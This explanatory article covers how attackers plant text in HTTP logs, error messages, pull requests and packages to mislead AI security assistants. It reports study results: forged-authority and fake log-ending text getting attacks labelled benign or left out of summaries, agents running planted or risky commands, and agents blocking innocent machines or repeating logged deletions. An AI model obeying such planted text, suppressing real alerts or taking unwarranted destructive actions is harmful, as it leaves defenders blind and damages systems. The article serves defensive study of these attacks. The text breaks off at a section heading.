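# Using AI to audit HTTP logs and review untrusted code: what happens when the model reads text written by an attacker

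## Why security assistants read text written by attackers

A security assistant is a language model that an organisation uses to read logs, alerts or code and report on security. People used to do most of this reading. Programmers checked each other's changes, and logs and alerts went to analysts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Models now do much of this work. Google said in June 2026 that its alert-reading product had investigated more than 5 million alerts and took 60 seconds to do what typically took an analyst 30 minutes, according to TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

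Strangers write much of the text that security assistants read, and some of those strangers are the attackers the assistants are meant to catch. For example, anyone who visits a website writes part of its log, and anyone who proposes a change to an open-source program writes the change's description. Such text is called attacker-controlled input, which means text the assistant reads whose content an attacker can choose. An attacker who suspects that a model will read the text can tailor it to the model.

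### From a web request to a log entry

A browser that wants a page sends the server a short block of text. The first line gives the address it wants, and the lines after it, called headers, carry details such as the browser's name and the page the visitor came from. The server replies, then writes one line about the exchange into its access log. The operator sets the layout of that line with a template, and the server fills in the blanks for each request. Apache's *Log Files*, from an older edition of the manual for a widely used web server program, explains the usual template with a sample entry. For a visit to an imaginary town library, which keeps its members' newsletter behind a password, the same template would give something like this:

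```
203.0.113.24 - maria [03/Dec/2026:09:14:07 +0000] "GET /members/newsletter HTTP/1.1" 401 512 "https://library.example/" "ExampleBrowser/7.1"
```

Each named part of an entry is a log field. From left to right:

| Field | Value in this entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 203.0.113.24 | The server, from the connection |
| Identity check | - | An old feature, nearly always blank |
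| Attempted username | maria | The visitor |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 09:14:07 | The server's clock |
| Request line, with the requested address | GET /members/newsletter HTTP/1.1 | The visitor |
| Status code | 401 | The server |
| Size of the reply | 512 | The server |
| Referring page | https://library.example/ | The visitor |
| Browser name | ExampleBrowser/7.1 | The visitor |

The status code 401 means that the server refused the request because it lacked a valid login. "Maria" is therefore only what somebody typed, and Apache warns that a username beside a 401 "may be bogus". The browser name is whatever the visitor's software reports about itself, so a visitor who writes their own software can put a paragraph of English there.

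Visitors can also influence the fields that the server fills in, although they can't write a sentence in a status code. Requesting a page that does not exist produces a 404, and connecting through an intermediary puts the intermediary's network address in the log.

Other logs also contain text that attackers can write. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published in September 2025, the security consultant Tom Neaves examined the Windows record of failed logins. The documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters, but when he submitted one with 120, the log kept all of it.

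### How log entries and code reach a model

Entries from many machines flow into a SIEM, which collects logs and alerts for a SOC to search. A SIEM raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as fifty failed logins in a minute. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, describe the common way of adding a model, in which software fetches a batch of entries or alerts, pastes them into the model's prompt (the text it receives), and requests a label, a summary or a recommended response. In the simplest version they tested, the software put each entry straight into the prompt as a row of field names and values.

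Commercial products follow this outline. Elastic's *Attack Discovery* describes a feature that sends a model up to 100 alerts at a time by default, with a maximum of 500. The operator chooses which fields to send and which ones the software masks. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that returns a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and an explanation.

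Choosing which log fields the model reads gives the operator some control, but probably less than it seems to, because the sender writes the requested address and the browser name, which are among the fields an analyst most wants to see. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that text researchers sent in the browser-name field reached the model in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist and altered its summary of raw log entries. Google has since changed the product.

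Code from outsiders reaches the model through pull requests. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, an outsider who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which contains the proposed change, a title and a description, for review before anyone merges it. Submitting it can start the project's build pipeline, the automated jobs that test and release code. As Microsoft described the process in June 2026, GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner, and a model on that machine receives the title, description, changed lines and comments in its prompt. The surrounding software then acts on the model's output.

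An assistant that can call tools, for instance to run commands or post comments, is an agent. A review agent reads pull requests and comments on them, approves them or rejects them. It gets the raw text, including comments that GitHub hides from people viewing the page. The runner may also hold passwords and access keys, so someone who misleads the agent could do more harm.

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, and its author controls even more of the text that a model reads. A scanner for malicious software unpacks the package and passes its files to a model. The package's author supplied everything in those files, including the code and the comments that explain it.

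### One stream of text

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. When the library's website looks up "maria" in its database, a well-built site sends the lookup command and the name separately, a technique called a parameterised query. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to search for. A site that joins the command and the name into one piece of text is open to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, and the database runs it.

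A language model receives the operator's request to summarise last night's log and the log itself as one long text, with no separate slot for data. Software splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly computes a likely next token and adds it to the end. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for an interview, the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

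Developers can help by training a model to give the operator's words priority and by putting labels around the log to mark it as data. In David C's view, though, these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never get a fix as complete as the parameterised query. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to the old American telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so callers could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

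The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its developer's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker's words arrive in something the model looks up. The paper called this indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in data that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator.

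Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on small applications of their own, and on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. Bing Chat followed text hidden in a web page that the user had open, including the kinds of requests that its filters blocked when a user typed them. A comment inside an imported package could steer Copilot's suggestions, but much less reliably when the comment was in a larger program. They gave demonstrations but no success rates, and better models have long since replaced the ones they tested. Their account of how an attacker's text reaches the model remains relevant, and it already included automated defences such as spam filters among the likely targets.

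### The older trick of log forging

Attackers were misleading the readers of logs long before language models were used to read them. MITRE's *CWE-117*, part of a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes log forging. In the usual version, a program copies a visitor's input straight into its log, and the visitor enters a line break followed by text formatted like a log entry. The log then contains an extra line about an event that never happened. According to MITRE, an attacker can use this to add false entries, cover their tracks, shift blame to someone else, or corrupt the file so that automatic tools cannot process it. MITRE drew up this list for conventional programs, but it closely resembles the harms now being studied for language models.

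Log forging also worked on people. INCIBE's *CVE-2001-1556* records an Apache flaw that let visitors put control characters, invisible codes that affect how a screen displays text, into the log. An administrator who opened the log with ordinary Unix tools could miss whole requests or see false source addresses.

The remedy is escaping, which means writing special characters in a visible and harmless form. Apache's server has escaped the request line and headers since version 2.0.46, but gaps still turn up. *CVE-2024-47252* (Covener, 2025) describes a low-severity flaw that could let text from a visitor's encrypted connection reach the log unescaped in some configurations.

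Escaping works because a conventional program gives special meaning to a short, known list of characters. An English sentence need not contain any of them, so it can pass unchanged into the browser-name field. The resulting log is an accurate record of what the visitor sent, and the deception takes place later, when a model reads the entry. Some attackers also adapt the older method of forging log entries by writing text that imitates the end of the log and the start of an official verdict. Pandey and Bhujang call this context manipulation, and it exploits the model's lack of fixed rules about where an entry stops.

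### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, cannot do and knows. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, the attacker is an outsider who can send traffic to an organisation's public services. They have no password or access to the internal network, and they cannot alter a log entry once the logging system has received it. They know that a model will read the logs, but not how the operator has worded its instructions. They can influence the model only through a few log fields.

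The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters, and it differs between logs and code. A website visitor can send a thousand differently worded requests very cheaply, but normally won't learn how the assistant interpreted them. Pandey and Bhujang did not test an attacker who watches the results and tries again. David C expects real attackers to need several tries, which gives a defender who records failed tool calls some chance of noticing them early.

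An attacker who submits a pull request can often read the review agent's comments, edit the text and resubmit it. In a public project, the attacker can also read the settings of the automated jobs to learn which tools the agent has. Microsoft found someone planting text in a copy of a large documentation project, apparently to practise before trying the real one. Adaptive attackers, who change their text after seeing how a defence responds, are harder to stop than a fixed list of known attacks, so a defence that performs well on the list may still fail against them.

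In all these cases the attacker cannot rewrite the operator's instructions, change the model or edit the fields that the server fills in, so a defender can base defenses on these three things. An intruder who already controls the logging machine is a different and worse problem.

### Injected instructions and false claims

An injected instruction tells the model to do something, such as leave an entry out of the summary. A false claim is attacker text that misstates the facts without giving an instruction. For example, a visitor might send the library a browser name that labels the traffic as the library's own scheduled security scan, or someone might write in a pull request description that the security team has already checked the code.

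A model that never obeyed instructions in its data could still be misled by false claims there, because it has to read the data and draw conclusions from it. Claims such as "this traffic comes from a scheduled scan" are also often true. Legitimate scanners identify themselves in the browser-name field, and honest programmers mention that a colleague has reviewed their work. The lines of research that David C lists (detecting injection attempts, training models to put the operator first, marking which text is data) all concern the distinction between instructions and data, so they don't address false claims within the data. The only remedy is to check each claim against something the attacker could not have written, for example by confirming that the network address belongs to the scanner or that the project's own record shows the review.

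Attacks often combine an order with a false claim. In one attack from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attacker poses as a SOC administrator and gives an order in that role. When Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini, already an old model by 2026, to label log entries, bare orders to disregard earlier instructions never got an attack past it, while forged authority often did. The experiment cannot show whether the false claim made the difference, because the bare orders also used a stock phrase that developers have probably trained models to reject.

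### Four harms

John Seymour of Salesforce, in a poster for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, sorts the possible results into four categories: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and attacker-directed tool calls (Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*). The library contains an example of each.

The simplest harm is a missed attack. Suppose someone spends the night trying stolen passwords on the library members' accounts and adds a line of text that leads the assistant to call the traffic routine. The morning report then omits the attack. Causing an assistant to label an attack harmless, or to omit it, is called suppression.

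An invented attack sends staff to investigate the wrong computer. In one of Neaves's demonstrations for LevelBlue, which used a model he did not name, the summary listed failed logins from one computer as coming from the payroll computer. At the library, somebody would unplug the payroll computer and spend the morning examining it while the attacker continued elsewhere.

An attacker can also stop the analysis. If a visitor fills a field with so much text that a batch of a hundred alerts no longer fits in the prompt, or with text that the model refuses to process, nobody reads the other ninety-nine. Greshake and colleagues foresaw a slower variant, in which planted text gives the model a long and pointless task.

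An attacker can hijack a tool only if the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools itself. If the library's assistant can block network addresses, an instruction planted in the text it reads might get it to block the branch library across town. The attacker can do this without breaking into anything because the library has already given the agent permission to block addresses.

The first three harms require no tools, so taking an assistant's tools away does not make it safe. Pandey and Bhujang studied only assistants without tools, and they point out that a wrong label or summary can by itself delay the response to a break-in. The categories can also overlap. An assistant that reports a real attack with the wrong source address has partly missed that attack and also partly invented one.

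### Why the defender cannot throw the text away

A security assistant has to read the four log fields where visitors can plant text, because those fields can contain the attack. If the library withheld them, the model would learn that the server refused somebody at 09:14, but not what they had asked for. An SQL injection attempt, for example, may sit entirely in the requested address. According to Pandey and Bhujang, logs differ from the web pages in earlier research mainly because one request carries both the attack and the words meant to excuse it, and the server records them together with no extra effort from the attacker. An ordinary assistant also loses little by skipping a doubtful web page, whereas a SOC's job is to find doubtful log entries, so it can't skip them.

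Removing only the suspicious sentence also loses evidence. An ordinary browser's user-agent string doesn't contain advice for a security analyst, so the sentence may be the best sign in the log entry that someone is attacking and expects a model to read it. Code review poses a similar problem. A review agent could ignore all comments and descriptions, but the description states what the change is for, and without it neither a person nor a model can tell whether the code does what its author said it would.

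## Log entries that change a label, a summary or a recommendation

An assistant with no tools can do harm only through what people read: a label on a log entry, a summary of traffic, or advice on what to do next. Pandey and Bhujang tested the same kinds of planted text on all three tasks. The results differed so much between tasks that a figure for one does not reliably predict the others. All the results come from GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

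### One model, three tasks

For each task, a program generated 200 log entries from templates, 120 of them malicious. The field names and attack types followed two public research datasets, and the malicious entries recorded attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and scans for weak points. The program then added attacker text to each malicious entry, in a field chosen at random from those an outsider can write, and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged. GPT-4o mini read the entries one at a time.

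Pandey and Bhujang used four classes of attacker text. Plain orders told the model to disregard its instructions. Text with forged authority posed as a note from somebody in charge of security. Text with imitated structure made it look as though the log had ended and an official verdict followed. The last class was an order made to look like encoded data. It failed, but nothing in it was actually encoded, so the result doesn't show what happens when an attacker does encode an order.

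Without defences, the attacks succeeded on these shares of the 120 malicious entries:

| Attacker text | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Forged authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated log structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A label counted as a success for the attacker if the model called the attack benign, and a recommendation counted if it advised doing nothing or discouraged staff from escalating. A summary counted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended by calling the entry harmless when its contents showed otherwise.

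The 68% for forged authority is about 82 of 120 attacks. With samples of this size, the margin of error is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the table doesn't show whether forged authority or imitated structure affects recommendations more. The big gaps are well outside that margin. Pandey and Bhujang also tried three simple defences, which lowered the average, but not to zero.

The researchers never tested the malicious entries without any attacker text, so we don't know how often GPT-4o mini mislabels them on its own. The zeros in the table partly fill this gap. The model labelled none of the attacks benign when a plain order accompanied them, so it could evidently recognise SQL injection and the other attacks, and the forged authority probably caused nearly all of the 82 failures. However, a plain order is itself suspicious and may have helped the model label the attacks correctly.

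### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Averaged over the four classes of text, the attacks corrupted 38% of summaries, compared with 21% of labels and 21% of recommendations. Imitated structure accounts for all of the summaries' higher average. Forged authority worked better on labels than on summaries.

Labeling a log entry takes one decision, and there is little doubt about the label when the requested address contains a fragment of SQL. A summary involves many smaller decisions, such as which facts to include and how certain to sound, and planted text can influence any of them. Imitated structure also provides what looks like a finished conclusion, which the model can simply paraphrase. In Pandey and Bhujang's example, an entry recorded an obvious SQL injection attempt, with a forged ending and verdict in the requested address, and GPT-4o mini described it as routine application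 traffic.

The looser scoring of summaries explains only a small part of the gap. A summary counted as corrupted if it merely played down the attack, while a label had to say "benign". Pandey and Bhujang separately counted the labels that played an attack down without calling it benign, and these stayed below 8% in every condition. Adding them to the 17% for imitated structure still leaves labels far below the 96% for summaries.

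Corrupted summaries are hard to detect automatically because they rarely call an entry benign outright. Suppose the library's security team runs a program that raises an alarm whenever the assistant calls an entry benign after a conventional rule has flagged it. Imitated structure corrupted about 115 of the 120 summaries, and by Pandey and Bhujang's count none of those contained an explicit benign label, so the program would have raised no alarms. With forged authority, it would have caught about 8 of the 59 corrupted summaries.

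The count of zero may be too low. The one corrupted summary that the paper quotes contains the words "has been classified as benign", so the scoring program may have missed some labels embedded in prose. Even so, a monitor that searches for a word can't find an attack that the summary never mentions. It would need to start from the alerts and check that each one appears in the summary.

Bad recommendations were rarer than bad summaries, but they can cause damage more easily, because telling a reader that a real attack requires no action gives them a reason not to open the log. A reader who sees a vague summary may still open it.

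### Summaries that alter facts

An attacker can change the details of an event in a model's summary without hiding the event. In the demonstrations that Neaves published for LevelBlue, the summaries still included the event, but one or two of its details were changed. He used logs from a web server, SSH (a remote-login service) and Windows, with a different unnamed model for each. In the first two logs, the planted text contained instructions to replace the traffic's source address and not to mention the change. Both summaries gave the false address as fact.

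The log still held the true address in both cases, since the server fills in that field. An analyst who reads only the summary would miss it, because a sentence in a field the attacker can write was enough to override it there. For the web server, Neaves got the same result whether the text was in the browser name or in the requested URL, which a visitor can type into an ordinary browser.

Neaves withheld the details of the Windows demonstration while he waited for Microsoft's response. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* published them in 2026. Neaves split the text between the username and the domain name, another field that Windows logs at length. The model's summary blamed the payroll computer and recommended, among other things, that staff check the false address for signs of known malicious activity. He had asked only for two altered facts, and the model derived the bad advice from them, much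 as an honest analyst would have. Microsoft decided that the long fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

These demonstrations show little more than that the attack is possible. Neaves gave no success rate. The web request was an ordinary visit to a home page, and the other two events were single failed logins, so his results don't show whether the same models would have misreported an obvious attack.

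An altered detail is hard to notice because the text around it still makes sense. *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson's poster from Microsoft at the 2026 DEF CON conference, describes a test that changed one piece of evidence per trial and gave it to an agent that triages alerts. Changing one field was enough to change the verdict, and the agent's reasoning stayed coherent. The poster's abstract gives no rates. If the finding holds up, a supervisor can't rely on a coherent explanation as a sign that the verdict is right. Wilson advises teams to start by tracking alerts that the agent closes silently, since a person at least looks at the ones it escalates needlessly.

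### Whether the text reaches the model

In all the tests so far, the model was certain to see the planted text because the researcher put it directly in the model's input. Many real assistants store log entries in a database and give the model only those that seem most relevant to the analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested an assistant of this type with planted text in the browser-name field. The text told the model to give an attacker's email address as the contact for the incident, and the attack counted as a success if the summary did so.

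The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%. The runs covered five small models that anyone can download, all released by 2024, under nine conditions. The average success rate across the models depended heavily on how many entries were in the batch:

| Entries in the batch | One planted entry | Several planted entries | One planted entry that resembles the analyst's question |
|---|---|---|---|
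| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (search never found it) |
| 100 | 0% (search never found it) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the zeros are not evidence about the models, because the text never reached them. In the other two cases, the search found the planted entry every time but the models ignored it, presumably because so much ordinary material surrounded it. Planting several copies made the text easier for the search to find but cut the success rate in the small batch by more than three quarters. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models may have taken the repetition for noise.

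The details are less certain than 2,250 runs would suggest. The entry written to resemble the question never reached the model from a batch of 50 but always reached it from a batch of 100. This odd result probably reflects the particular entries in each batch. Repeating the run many times on the same batch does not show what would happen with a different one.

The five models also differed in how often they followed the planted text over all nine conditions: Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 26.4% of runs, Mistral 7B in 26.0%, Llama 3.1 8B in 13.8%, Gemma 2 9B in 11.8% and Phi-3 Mini in 2.4%. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model by these rates, because a model may ignore an attacker's instructions for the same reason that it ignores the analyst's.

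Large batches offer less protection than the table implies, because analysts filter them by machine, hour and type of event until a few suspicious entries remain, and the attacker's entry is likely to be among them. A small organisation on a quiet night may have only a few entries to start with. According to Conference Intel's *Read Between The Logs*, the Gemini Cloud Assist feature that Tenable's researchers manipulated explained a single log entry.

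A real SIEM also processes log entries before the model reads them. It splits entries into fields, renames some, shortens others and may drop the rest, so text that works when a researcher pastes it into a prompt might not reach the model intact. In his DEF CON work at Salesforce, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive processing by a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reaches the agents built on it and changes what they do. In his abstract, he promises to separate realistic effects from theoretical ones but gives no figures. Pandey and Bhujang, who did not use a SIEM, say that shortening and reformatting fields could help or hurt an attacker.

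*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, found real applications more vulnerable than the laboratory set-ups that researchers usually test. It sent 143,745 queries in tests that included 37 real applications. The study covers applications of language models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about security products.

### Why the success rates differ so much

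*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the highest average attack success rate. Its benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain attacker text meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take control of what the assistant writes. Before the researchers added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models, which the abstract does not name, and 88.2% of the time at most. Attacks that spread the text over several entries also worked.

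Karanjai and colleagues call this passive prompt injection, because the text sits in storage until somebody asks the assistant about it. A visitor to the library's website could plant a sentence in the logs in March, and it would have no effect until an analyst asked the assistant to search the spring's logs in June.

The averages of 83.4% in LogInject and 16.1% in Emerging Evaluations Project measure different things, and neither is a rate of suppression. Concealing activity was only one of LogInject's four goals. Emerging Evaluations Project counted a run as a success when the summary repeated an email address. One of the successful summaries, from Mistral 7B, correctly reported a critical anomaly but included an instruction for staff to send the details to the attacker. That is a serious failure, though the attack was still in the report. Of the results above, only Pandey and Bhujang's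 column of labels measures suppression directly.

The choice of average matters just as much. The 16.1% figure includes conditions in which the text never reached the model, and would be higher without them. The 96% for imitated structure is the worst of the twelve results in Pandey and Bhujang's table, which average 27%. Quoting only the 96% or only the 27% could make the risk look large or small, even though both figures come from the same experiment on the same model.

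Most of these studies also used artificial logs, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the results. Attacks generated from templates tend to be textbook cases that a model should recognise easily, so planted text that makes it miss one must be fairly powerful. Real attacks often look much more like ordinary activity, so a reassuring sentence might need only a slight effect to make the model miss one, but the model might also have missed it without the planted text. Few of the studies report how often the model misses attacks when there is no planted text, and a success rate means little without that figure.

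### What newer models do

Results of this kind also go out of date. Besides testing GPT-4o mini, Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program to simulate a model, calibrated to earlier published findings about prompt injection. The program predicted that plain orders would get 92% of attacks labelled benign, but the figure for GPT-4o mini was zero. A prediction based on published findings was that far off for a model from 2024, so the figures for GPT-4o mini are a weak basis for predictions about models released two years later.

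Log entries that forge authority still fooled models in April 2026, although obvious orders had become easier for a model to spot. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool* describes a security practitioner's test that month of eight entries with planted text on a range of small downloadable models. Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the newer models, flagged four of the eight as threats and correctly described them as attempts to manipulate an AI. But it accepted a message that posed as an administrator's note about an authorised security test, as did every other model that produced usable answers.

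Some of the models described an entry correctly but gave it the wrong label. Gemma 4 26B described one requested domain name as suspicious and full of instruction-like text, then classed the event as informational. A team that acts only on the label can therefore miss an attack that the assistant has described. Eight entries are too few to estimate a success rate, and one model's answers to the same entry varied between runs. The title's claim that smarter models are easier to fool is also doubtful, because Qwen 3.5 9B resisted more of the planted text than the older models did.

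*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) tested Gemini 4, Google's current model, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. It is the only one of these studies known to cover a leading model of late 2026. Canale simulated a large company's systems, gave the model each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, and told it to treat every field as untrusted data. The model could then close the alert as benign or leave it for an analyst.

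Familiar, fixed instructions almost never worked. When Canale put them into every field the attacker could write to, they led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. They sometimes made Gemini 4 more suspicious. The samples were small, but the result agrees with what Pandey and Bhujang found for labels.

Canale then let the attacker adapt. A second model wrote a line of text for the fields the attacker controlled, was told only whether the alert was closed, and tried again if it wasn't. The lines that worked were cover stories, such as a program name suggesting that engineers had approved some debugging, or a ticket number in the reason given for emergency access. They made false claims rather than giving orders, so the instruction to treat every field as data did not stop them.

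| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed after four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed after eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

Planted text led Gemini 4 to close four of 24 attacks (17%). The model had already closed four others without any planted text, so the planted text doubled its mistakes. In a separate test with no attacker text, Gemini 4 closed so many alerts that 12 of the 39 attacks the system had detected had no alert left for an analyst to read. An organisation that guards only against planted text would miss the many errors the model makes without it.

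The 17% could be too low or too high for a real attacker. It could be too low because Gemini 3.1 flash-lite wrote the cover stories, and a stronger model might write better ones. Canale's budget also ran out after 28 attacks and four attempts each. It could be too high because a website visitor normally never learns the verdict, so the rate after one attempt is the fairer comparison. Also, only an insider or somebody who has already broken in can write to several of the tested fields, such as the reason for emergency access.

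Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker. Gemini 4 labeled the activity malicious in about 81% of attempts, and each attempt added another odd sentence to the log.

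## Log-reading agents that can run commands

A misled assistant without tools can only give people bad advice about a log, but an agent that can also run commands may act on that advice itself. Companies use such agents to find out why a service has failed and to repair it. The agent searches the logs for errors, decides on a cause, and then restarts a program, changes a setting or grants a missing permission.

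Error messages are an easy place to plant text, because programs often quote the input that caused the failure. Suppose the library's catalogue can't process a search and writes the visitor's search words into its error log. If those words look like instructions for fixing the fault, the agent will find them while searching the log for a fix. It can't ignore all repair advice in error messages, because genuine ones contain it too, such as the name of a missing component. A false claim about the right repair can therefore lead the agent to act just as an order would.

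### The LogJack experiment

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether agents run commands that an attacker has planted in cloud logs, which record what programs on rented servers do. In April 2026, Shah had eight models act as debugging assistants, with three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command before it could take effect.

The benchmark has 32 attack texts and 10 benign controls, all placed among realistic log entries in Amazon's cloud. Each attack text proposes a harmful command, such as one that gives an account more permissions or sends data to an outsider. Some are blatant orders. Others look like ordinary repair notes and cite invented company procedures, or split the command into pieces. The controls describe real faults without any planted text, and some record repairs that staff have already finished.

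Each model read each text five times under each of three prompts. The first prompt said the agent could investigate and fix problems. The second told it to report its findings and not carry out any fixes, and the third told it to carry out fixes directly. That makes 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model for each prompt. With the first prompt, the results were:

| Model | Copied the planted command (95% confidence interval) | Ran any risky command | Noticed the attack | Ran a risky command on benign controls |
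|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
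| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the differences between them are still striking because they all had the same tools, prompt and logs.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the 160 trials as independent, but there were only 32 different texts, and a model often did the same thing every time it read one. GPT-4o, for instance, never followed a blatant order in five trials but followed a disguised one all five times. If every text always produced the same result, Sonnet 4.6's score would be equivalent to 0 out of 32, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The texts were also fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test adaptive attackers.

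Six of the attack texts were written to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing, which can give the attacker control of the whole machine. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran the program in 29 of 30 trials, and four other models ran it at least five times. The two Claude models never ran it with any of the prompts. The third prompt, which pushed agents to act, raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19.

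### Influence without copying

A trial counted as copying only if the agent's first risky command matched the planted one word for word. Trials in which the agent rewrote the command, or ran a different one because of what it had read, did not count. Kimi K2.5 copied the planted command in 11.9% of trials but ran some risky command in 42.5%.

Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it ran other risky commands in 31 of its 160 trials. According to Shah, these were investigation and repair commands that the model came up with itself. The planted text very likely prompted most of these commands, because the model ran no risky commands in the 50 control trials.

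It is less clear how much harm the 31 commands would have done. The software identified risky commands by matching them against text patterns that Shah had not validated. The patterns covered access to passwords and keys as well as destructive actions, and a model that suspects an attack might have a good reason to check who has access to what. Still, an operator who saw only the 0% figure would wrongly conclude that attackers could not affect what Sonnet 4.6 did.

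### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 spotted most of the injection attacks but still ran risky commands in 19.4% and 15.6% of trials, respectively. Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are distinct abilities.

The totals alone don't prove that either model ran risky commands in a trial where it detected the attack. Sonnet 4.6 missed 45 attacks and ran risky commands in 31 trials, so all 31 could be among the trials where it missed the attack. The same is possible for Opus 4.6, which missed 32 attacks and ran risky commands in 25 trials.

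Two other results show more clearly that noticing an attack and resisting it can occur separately. Sonnet 4.6 missed the attack in 45 trials but did not copy the planted command in any of them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a text as suspicious and removed the outside address to which the planted command would have sent data, but it treated the rest of the command as a good repair and ran it. That would have changed a setting on a live system.

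A warning in the agent's report is therefore no evidence that the agent left the system alone. Whether a model gives a warning also depends on how the attack looks. Models that caught blatant orders failed consistently on the disguised repair notes, and so did the guardrail classifiers Shah tried. Devstral 2 123B justified its actions by saying that the log documented the solution.

### Risky commands without an attacker

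In the 50 control trials, where nobody had planted anything, Llama 3.3 70B ran a risky command 22 times (44%). Opus 4.6 did so nine times (18%), about as often as when there was an attack. An agent that treats logs as a list of things to do is dangerous even when there is no attack. For example, the library's log might record that staff deleted a damaged catalogue index on Tuesday and built a new one. If the agent reads this on Wednesday and repeats the deletion, it will delete the new index.

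There were only ten controls, and they were not copies of the attack entries with the planted text removed, so it is hard to say exactly how much difference the attacker made. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of agent incidents, recommends that benchmarks include a matched control for each condition and hazards that involve no attacker.

Agents that respond to break-ins also act too readily. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four models simulated break-ins and let them cut computers off from the network, block domains and reset accounts. Each model had 40 incidents. All four found the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets:

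| Model | Incidents with at least one wrong action | First action, on average (of 15 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | Step 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | Step 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | Step 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | Step 10.6 |

Every incident contained planted text, but it does not seem to account for most of these mistakes. Barnes counted an injection as successful when the agent's action used a detail that appeared only in the planted text. Injections written to fit the situation were the most effective and succeeded 15% to 25% of the time, while blatant orders succeeded at most 7% of the time. The planted text could also have misled agents in ways this count misses. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5 took over half of their actions without first fetching trusted evidence about the target, so an attacker might only need to make an innocent machine look slightly odd to get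 an agent to act against it.

An agent can make a bad repair even when it tries to fix an ordinary failure. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 repair tasks built on real open-source software, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of attempts. The failures included repairs that introduced a new and unsafe fault.

### Telling the agent not to carry out fixes

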